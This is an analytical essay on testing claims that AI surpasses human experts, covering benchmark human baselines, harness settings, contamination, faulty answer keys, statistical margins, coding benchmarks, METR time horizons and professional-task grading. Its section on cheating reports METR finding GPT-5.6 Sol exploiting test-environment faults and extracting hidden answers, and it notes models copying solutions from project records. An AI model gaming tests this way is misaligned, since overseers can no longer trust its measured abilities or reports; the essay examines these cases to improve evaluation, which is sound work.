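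In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people into this system as if they were models. On scientific and technical benchmarks, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with the experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. If these scores are taken at face value, AI passed the typical expert in 2025 but not the committees or the top performers.

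These levels are based on only two to four scores for most groups. One score for top performers comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The committee's level is based on the pooled 35 percent from the FrontierMath contest and a figure for agreement between experts on a finance benchmark, which isn't a test score. For GPQA Diamond, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores, 81.2 percent from the benchmark's original paper and 69.7 percent from experts recruited by OpenAI. A model that scored 75 percent would therefore be above or below expert level depending on which experts it was compared with.

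The lab also had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. Researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method measures difficulty by how much models struggle, so it gave average people a lot of credit for common sense. Filling in some of the missing scores with guesses moved most expert groups back above average people.

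A group's position on this scale therefore depends heavily on which tests it took, which makes the position weak evidence for the 2023 claim. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* favors a profile with a separate level for each ability, on which testers can place different groups of people. It also warns that a sample of all ages and health conditions may set an easier standard for AI than educated, healthy adults would. A fair comparison between fields would require the same experts to take several of the tests given to the models.

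### Harness, retries and budget

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent, published on the same day, show that the AI's test conditions need as much care as the humans'. OpenAI had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to explain how such a gap can arise. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to a sixth.

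OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but it also uses these settings in its products. People remember their plan from one move to the next, so a harness that lets the model do the same is fairer for comparing it with humans. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. That makes it better for comparing models with each other, which is not what the 2023 claim is about.

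A harness can also contain human expertise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. Much of the success on the first game is due to the people who designed the strategy. The draft bars human help during a test, but it should also require developers to submit the harness before anyone on their team has seen the tasks.

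Settings within a harness also affect the score. Under the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and oddly, it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Under the second harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent across the six settings. Reporting only the best of six results makes a system look better, just as reporting its best retry does, although here the average was still 98.3 percent. ARC-AGI-2 has a simpler rule for retries, giving both people and AI two attempts at each puzzle.

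Budgets are harder to match, because there is no set way to convert tokens (the units of text that a model processes) into hours of human work. FrontierMath ends an attempt at one million tokens. ARC-AGI-3 stops a model on any level where it has used five times the human median number of actions, though because the score is squared, finishing a level at that limit would earn only 4 percent anyway. Even with equal working time, a developer can gain an advantage by running a thousand copies of a model for an hour and submitting their most common answer. The draft permits this but requires testers to publish the cost.

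Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. This difference in cost doesn't matter for a claim about skill, but it would count against the system under a rule like LEAP's, which caps the cost at five times that of human labour.

### Contamination and private questions

If test problems appear in a model's training data, the model can recall answers that a person has to work out. People can also know a problem in advance, and Epoch AI removed one from its mathematics contest because a participant had written it.

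A developer can search its training data for the test questions, though a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually have to rely on scores. If a model gets 90 percent on last year's examination and 70 percent on this year's, while human candidates find the two equally hard, the model may well have seen last year's questions. Memorised details in a model's reasoning can also reveal that it has seen material from a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on ARC-AGI-2, matched numbers to the colours the benchmark uses for them. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

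That is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show that private answers leaked, because anyone can download the public puzzles. The paper suggests a subtler problem. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model may then do well on private puzzles it has never seen, because little about them is new to it. Keeping the test set private therefore prevents memorisation of its answers but not this kind of practice.

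Whether such practice is unfair depends on the claim being tested. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how well a system copes with something new, so heavy rehearsal defeats its purpose. ARC Prize responded by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Practice is fairer in a test of legal skill, because lawyers also practise for years on similar cases, but a model may have learned the format of the test and little that transfers to real clients.

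Private questions also become less secret with use. To test a commercial model, testers have to send the questions to its developer's servers, which is why ARC Prize calls one of its sets "semi-private". Published scores leak information too. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitions on the first ARC benchmark returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a program, each with a true success rate of 50 percent and independent results. The best version will typically score about 62 or 63 percent, and the team will keep it, although it's no better than the others.

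A developer may have access to problems from a benchmark described as private. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but under the draft's sixth clause, FrontierMath wouldn't qualify if OpenAI entered a system.

### Wrong answer keys

Secrecy makes errors harder to find, because fewer people can check the questions. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, then estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

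The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026 and addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest, 19 of the 50 problems had errors, and Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. The first estimate of the error rate was too low by a factor of about eight, even though specialists had checked the problems. Auditors have found serious faults in coding benchmarks too.

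Errors in an answer key affect fixed thresholds more than comparisons. Suppose the key is wrong on a tenth of questions, and no one gives the same wrong answers as the key. A system that correctly solves 90 percent will score 81, and experts who solve 80 percent will score 72. The system's lead shrinks only from ten points to nine, but a forecast that required a score of 85 percent would fail. The FrontierMath corrections fit this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

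The MIT teams took the old version, so their scores of 19 and 35 percent can't fairly be compared with a model's score on the new one unless Epoch AI regrades their answers with the corrected key. An AI-assisted review might also be more likely to miss some errors than others. Reviewers have a reason to check a question when a model's answer differs from the key, but if the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it gets credit and the error may remain. Human reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of questions on which the models' answers match the key.

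### When a lead is large enough

Even with a correct key and fair conditions, a system can come out ahead by luck. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if testers drew a different set of similar questions. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/43), or about 7.5 points. (Two of the problems are public, so scores normally come from the other 41, which makes little difference.)

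Suppose mathematicians are known to score exactly 50 percent on problems of this kind. A system that scores 60 percent leads by ten points, which is only 1.3 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from about 45 to 75 percent, which includes the human score. If the system were no better than the mathematicians, it would get a lead this large about one time in ten. The usual standard for statistical significance requires a lead of about two standard errors, or nearly 15 points here.

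The human score is also an estimate, so it adds uncertainty to the comparison. If the two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. But when people and AI answer the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ affect the gap. Suppose that on 43 problems, the system alone solves b = 8, the experts alone solve c = 4, both solve 18 and neither solves 13. The difference is (b − c)/n, or 9.3 points, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 7.9 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 10.7 points. Using the same questions makes the estimate more precise, but the lead is still too small to establish that the system is better.

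This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of experts, which needs a separate adjustment, especially in small studies. In the MIT contest, o4-mini solved 5 of 23 problems, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Its three-point lead over the average team is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better, even before accounting for differences between teams.

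Other gaps are too wide to be luck. A score of 84.6 percent on the 120 puzzles in an ARC-AGI-2 test set has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the average person's score is more than seven standard errors lower. On the 55 games of ARC-AGI-3, the standard error of Astra's 62.7 percent is at most about 6.5 points, so chance can't account for the 37-point gap between the two harnesses.

Detecting a modest lead takes many more questions than Tier 4 has. If a system scores 60 percent and the human score is known to be 50, the 95 percent interval around the system's score excludes 50 only if the test has about 93 questions or more. With 93 questions, a system whose true lead is ten points would still pass only about half the time, and it would need about 190 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The draft sets a higher minimum of 400 because it uses a stricter interval and has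 to measure the experts too.

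## Testing the claim in coding

Programming is one of the easier fields in which to test the 2023 claim, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. But these checks cover only part of a programmer's job. In the best-known tests, a system repairs real software, solves contest problems, or completes projects that people have also been timed on.

### Repairs to real repositories

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an "issue", a written report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone has already submitted a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept, or merge. The AI system gets the issue and the code from before that fix, and must write its own.

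The change must then pass every test in two sets, both hidden from the system. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second should pass both before and after the change, which catches damage to other features. A pass shows that the new code behaves as the tests require, but not that it is readable or that a maintainer would want it.

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems limited the score. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults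 in at least 59.4 percent of these problems.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't give. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, but its description covers only one.

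The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 did not reliably solve. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent.

If a forecast required a score of 90 percent, a system would have to solve 450 problems. Only 418 lie outside the faulty group, so it would have to pass at least 32 faulty ones by guessing the missing details or remembering the original fix. Remembering is plausible, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. It also reports that every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A system that was excellent at programming but had never seen the fixes could therefore fail the criterion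 while a worse one that had seen them passed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built on the same design. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken.

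That estimate comes from two reviews of the same 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, which is 27.4 percent of the public set. In the other review, five software engineers checked each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 percent of the set. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

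Some of the faults make tasks too easy. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Systems can also pass tasks with other faults. The top score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes, but there were only 482 tasks that the engineers hadn't judged broken, so the best system must have passed at least 105 that they had. Even if it passed all 69 lenient tasks, at least 36 of those 105 had a different main fault.

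The system may have worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or it may have copied an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

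A criterion of 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro has therefore been met, but the score isn't enough to tell how many of the tasks the system really solved. Deleting the broken tasks would help, and either benchmark would still have at least the 300 tasks the draft requires. But the models would still have memorized answers, and there would still be no human baseline. People originally fixed each issue, but no group of experts has been scored on all the tasks under the same conditions as the models.

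### Contest problems

Programming contests already have a human baseline. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics and from Codeforces, a site that runs frequent online contests. A typical problem is a short, exact puzzle. It might describe a network of 200,000 roads and ask for a program that finds the shortest route under some awkward restriction within two seconds. The program passes if it gives the right output for every hidden test within the limits on time and memory. The researchers collect problems as contests finish, before solutions spread online.

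Codeforces rates people and problems on the same scale. A contestant with rating r has a chance of 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)) of solving a problem of difficulty d. Someone rated 2,400 should solve 50 percent of problems rated 2,400, about 91 percent of those rated 2,000, and about 9 percent of those rated 2,800. LiveCodeBench Pro estimates a model's rating from the problems it solves, so the model can be compared with the people who enter these contests.

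Programming contests offer a much better comparison with people than SWE-bench does, and their problems rarely have ambiguous instructions. But contestants are not representative of working programmers, since many are students and many excellent engineers have never entered a contest. The problems also leave out most of the job, such as finding the relevant part of a large program that other people wrote, or asking a client what an unclear request means.

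A single rating also combines different abilities. Olympiad medallists sorted LiveCodeBench Pro's problems by the kind of thinking they need, and mid-2025 models did better on problems where a known technique applied than on those where the solver had to notice something new. A criterion based on this benchmark could be precise and hard to dispute, but meeting it would show only that AI beats people at contest programming.

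### Long tasks timed against people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any features.

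Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated the length of the rest. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and software graded the results. The researchers then fitted this curve to each system's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

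Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, h is its time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logs cancel and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. At an 80 percent chance, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) equals log 4 and the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The 50 percent horizon is 10.7 times as long, which makes β about 0.58 with natural logs. On the logistic curve through these two points, the model has a 71 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 43 percent for an eight-hour task and 33 percent for a sixteen-hour task.

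For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80 percent horizon was only four to six times shorter than the 50 percent one. The curve for Opus 4.5 is flatter, so its 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours is a weaker guide to what it can do reliably. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which isn't credible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

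The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a system can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

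The larger difficulty for the 2023 claim is that a horizon doesn't directly compare a system with experts. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts (51 percent) on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and the study used only the successful attempts to estimate task lengths. A system that succeeds half the time might therefore be about as good as the people METR hired. To find out, a tester would have to compare their success rates on the same tasks, with the same time allowed.

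A model's measured time horizon also depends on which people are timed. When METR timed a small number of repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would be only 16 to 58 minutes for someone who already knew the code. METR therefore compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

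### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

A horizon can also depend on how the testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

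| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A forecast that AI would reach a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, would be wrong under the first rule and right under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of these values robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could do without cheating, because it never had to attempt some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill. Excluding cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

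METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from only 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that the new time horizons mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. A month later, METR (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Above that length, the curve depends on very few results. If a suite has only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, a system that passes seven of them instead of five could have a far higher estimated horizon. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, raising the chance of success at a given length from 50 to 70 percent makes the horizon about four times as long.

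METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of questions about the quality of arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

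Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than before. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

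The difference probably comes partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when software can check the answer. Tasks with checkable answers are also convenient for benchmarks. Automatically scored coding tests therefore tend to contain the kind of work AI has improved at most, so a high score is weaker evidence about the rest of a programmer's job.

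### From passing tests to usable software

Programmers usually need a colleague to approve their code, and METR (2026) tested whether AI-written changes would get that approval. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged.

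METR treated this 68 percent as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' results by it. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other features or failed to fix the issue.

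We can be more certain that this gap exists than how large it is. The 68 percent is based on only 47 human fixes, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent, but the uncertainty in the human figure means it could be anywhere from about 42 to 62 percent. The evidence that the gap is growing is also weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR looked only at models that had led the field at their release.

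METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by November 2026, so current systems may do considerably better.

This study and OpenAI's audit, which found the tests in the same benchmark too strict, can both be right because they looked at different cases. OpenAI examined problems that a model often failed, while METR mostly examined changes that passed. A test can reject a good repair because of a function's name and also accept a messy one. METR also checked some failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a change that the maintainers would have accepted. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 19 percent.

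Longer work may show a similar gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally imply much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. These data have the advantage of coming from real work, but employees choose which tasks to give AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, the measured horizon could stay flat while ability rises.

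Output has also grown less than activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180 percent rise in activity, each release would take more than twice as much activity as before.

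One explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. Another is that people still have to decide what to build and then review and test the code, and they can't do this any faster. A company that hired a hundred brilliant programmers but no more reviewers might see the same pattern. The finding is therefore good evidence that more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, which matters for the part of OpenAI's sentence about matching a large corporation's output, but it is weak evidence on whether AI is better than experts at programming.

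### A criterion for coding

A coding criterion for the 2023 claim should compare AI and experts on new work and let people who would have to live with the code judge it. The following rules would add to the draft for the field of computing and mathematics:

1. The tasks come from private codebases and cover software development, security and data work. Experienced programmers write the tasks for the test instead of adapting old pull requests. At least 100 tasks take an expert more than 16 hours.
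2. Experts get paid time to learn each codebase before they start. They and the AI systems then receive the same instructions and documents.
3. Three maintainers of the codebase, who don't know who wrote a change, vote on whether to merge it. They can run automated tests, but the tests don't decide the result. Both sides may revise a change once after written comments, which replaces the draft's limit of one answer per task.
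4. The instructions list what is forbidden. A change that takes its answer from hidden tests or from a later version of the code fails, whether a person or an AI submitted it.
5. A system wins if maintainers accept more of its changes than the median expert's, by the margin the draft requires. Its acceptance rate on the tasks above 16 hours must also be at least as high as the median expert's.

Under these rules, a good change can't be rejected because of a quirk in a hidden test, and fooling the tests isn't enough to pass. Maintainers may become stricter or more relaxed by 2033, but the same people will judge the system's changes and the expert's at the same time. If they accept 68 percent of the median expert's changes, as they did of the human fixes in METR's study, a system would need roughly 76 percent of its changes accepted to win on 400 tasks.

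Companies should nominate their best programming system, which may not be their best general one. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The test would cost about $1.8 million, which is expensive, though not by the standards of AI companies. If 300 tasks take an average of four hours and 100 take an average of 24, one attempt at each takes 3,600 hours. Three experts per task would need 10,800 hours, or about $1.1 million at $100 an hour. If three AI systems also attempted every task, the maintainers would have 2,400 changes to review. Each change would get three reviews, then three more after revision. At half an hour per review, that would take another 7,200 hours and cost about $0.7 million. Blind review could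 fail if AI systems have a recognisable style, so the testers should ask the maintainers to guess who wrote each change and publish how often they were right.

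## Testing the claim in analysis and professional reasoning

A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't test a legal opinion or a hiring plan that way. Two good lawyers may advise the same client differently without either being wrong. In these fields, an AI system's score depends heavily on who grades the work and what the tester asks them to judge.

Experts judging the same work disagree more than outsiders might expect. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If one committee accepts a paper written by an AI system, the paper may therefore be good, or the system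 may have been lucky.

### Three ways to grade the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asks professionals to compare an AI system's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, grades work against rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects and asks whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

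| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work | 480 tasks that professionals wrote for the benchmark | 240 projects, mostly past freelance jobs |
| Occupations | 44 mainly digital occupations in nine sectors | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 23 categories of freelance work, including architecture, video and data analysis |
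| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | An AI model with a rubric | Three trained evaluators per project |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | No figure in the review | 94.4% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | No figure in the review | 2.5% (Manus, a commercial agent) |
| Later leading score | 83% reported for GPT-5.4 | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

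The percentages in the last two rows measure different things. GDPval's scores are the share of comparisons in which graders found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The APEX-Agents score comes from checking answers against a rubric, without comparing them to human work.

### Blind comparison

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. Graders from the same occupation read the request and rank the unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour per comparison. For the main results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each output. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

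Graders who agree 71 percent of the time can still often be wrong. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better, there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the better one with probability q. Two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.71 when q is about 0.82. If an AI system is truly better on 80 percent of tasks, a single grader would judge it better on only about 69 percent (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18). A majority of three would judge it better on about 75 percent.

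Random disagreement between graders therefore pulls scores towards 50 percent but doesn't push them past it. This makes noisy grading much less of a problem for a criterion that only requires AI to be ahead than for one that requires, say, an 80 percent win rate. A preference that the graders share is a bigger problem because it can change who wins. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so graders who cared more about appearance would have favoured Claude. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files and formatting carefully, its win rate rose by five points. That gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, although clients do care about tidy slides.

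### What to do with ties

Suppose an AI system wins 40 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 20 and loses 40. It scores 40 percent if only wins count, 50 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and 60 percent if each tie counts as a win. Only the 60 percent score suggests that the AI is ahead, but the professionals also won or tied 60 comparisons. The two sides are level, and only counting ties as half a win reflects that.

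OpenAI's headline figures count ties as successes. Opus 4.1 scored 47.6 percent, so it lost 52.4 percent of comparisons, more than it could have won even if there were no ties. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 67 percent, still a clear lead. The standard GPT-5.2 model had 50 percent wins and 21 percent ties, so it trailed the Pro version by three points on OpenAI's measure but by ten on wins alone.

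AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* gives a later figure, but it is a much weaker source than a paper by the people who ran the test. If the 83 percent includes ties, GPT-5.4 lost 17 percent of comparisons, and it won more often than it lost only if it won more than 17 percent outright. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

GDPval is the best evidence so far that AI has outperformed professionals at tasks resembling office work. But OpenAI built the test and also makes the models that score highest on it, so the draft would exclude GDPval, like FrontierMath, if OpenAI entered a system.

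### Rubrics in law, finance and medicine

In one APEX-Agents task, a lawyer has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folder of documents also contains another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI model then checks whether the answer includes the facts listed in a rubric. This costs far less than hiring lawyers to compare memos, and it leaves less room for taste, because the model only has to check whether the memo mentions each fact.

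The drawback is that Brand and Burnham report no human score to compare with the leading model's 30 percent, although experts completed a sample of the tasks to show how long they take. Even a practising lawyer who wrote sound advice might leave out some of the listed facts. Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so they may be less like ordinary legal and financial work.

Benchmarks in medicine can have the same problem. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 63.4 percent on HealthBench Professional and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 percent. The procedure uses another model, GPT-5.4, to grade answers and adjusts scores for length, presumably because a long answer can earn points by mentioning everything. OpenAI's table has no score for doctors, so it doesn't show whether either model beats a physician.

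Agents' Last Exam covers more professions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes over 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Automatic checks and AI judges compare the system's files with hidden reference answers. Astra scored 59.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5 percent. A reference answer shows what the task's author wanted, which may be more or less than a typical expert would produce in the time available.

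A rubric can also give the wrong weight to a mistake. If a legal memo covers ten equally weighted points and gets only the filing deadline wrong, it scores 90 percent, even though that mistake may lose the client the case.

### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika and colleagues tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They switched to asking whether the AI's deliverable was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Counting ties as successes makes sense for judging whether a client would pay, but a tie would not satisfy the 2023 claim, which says that AI will exceed experts. This makes no difference at the current scores, because AI loses most comparisons.

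The graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 3 percent of deliverables would agree 94.2 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The real graders were probably much better than that, but we can't tell that from the agreement rate. When they compared two AI deliverables, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work improves. The average acceptance decision took only 11.4 minutes, which may be enough to notice a corrupted video but not a subtle error in an architect's plan.

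The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest scores, which are 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1 percent as the top score in July, a difference of less than one project in 240. Even allowing for a standard error of about 2.4 points, Fable 5's score is well above the 2.5 percent at the benchmark's launch.

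Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The first models had an hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other two models, because it costs more to run.

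The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human graders. It adjusted the judge to match human acceptance rates for four older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. If a forecast had required a 15 percent acceptance rate, both models would have met it with the AI judge, but neither would have with human graders.

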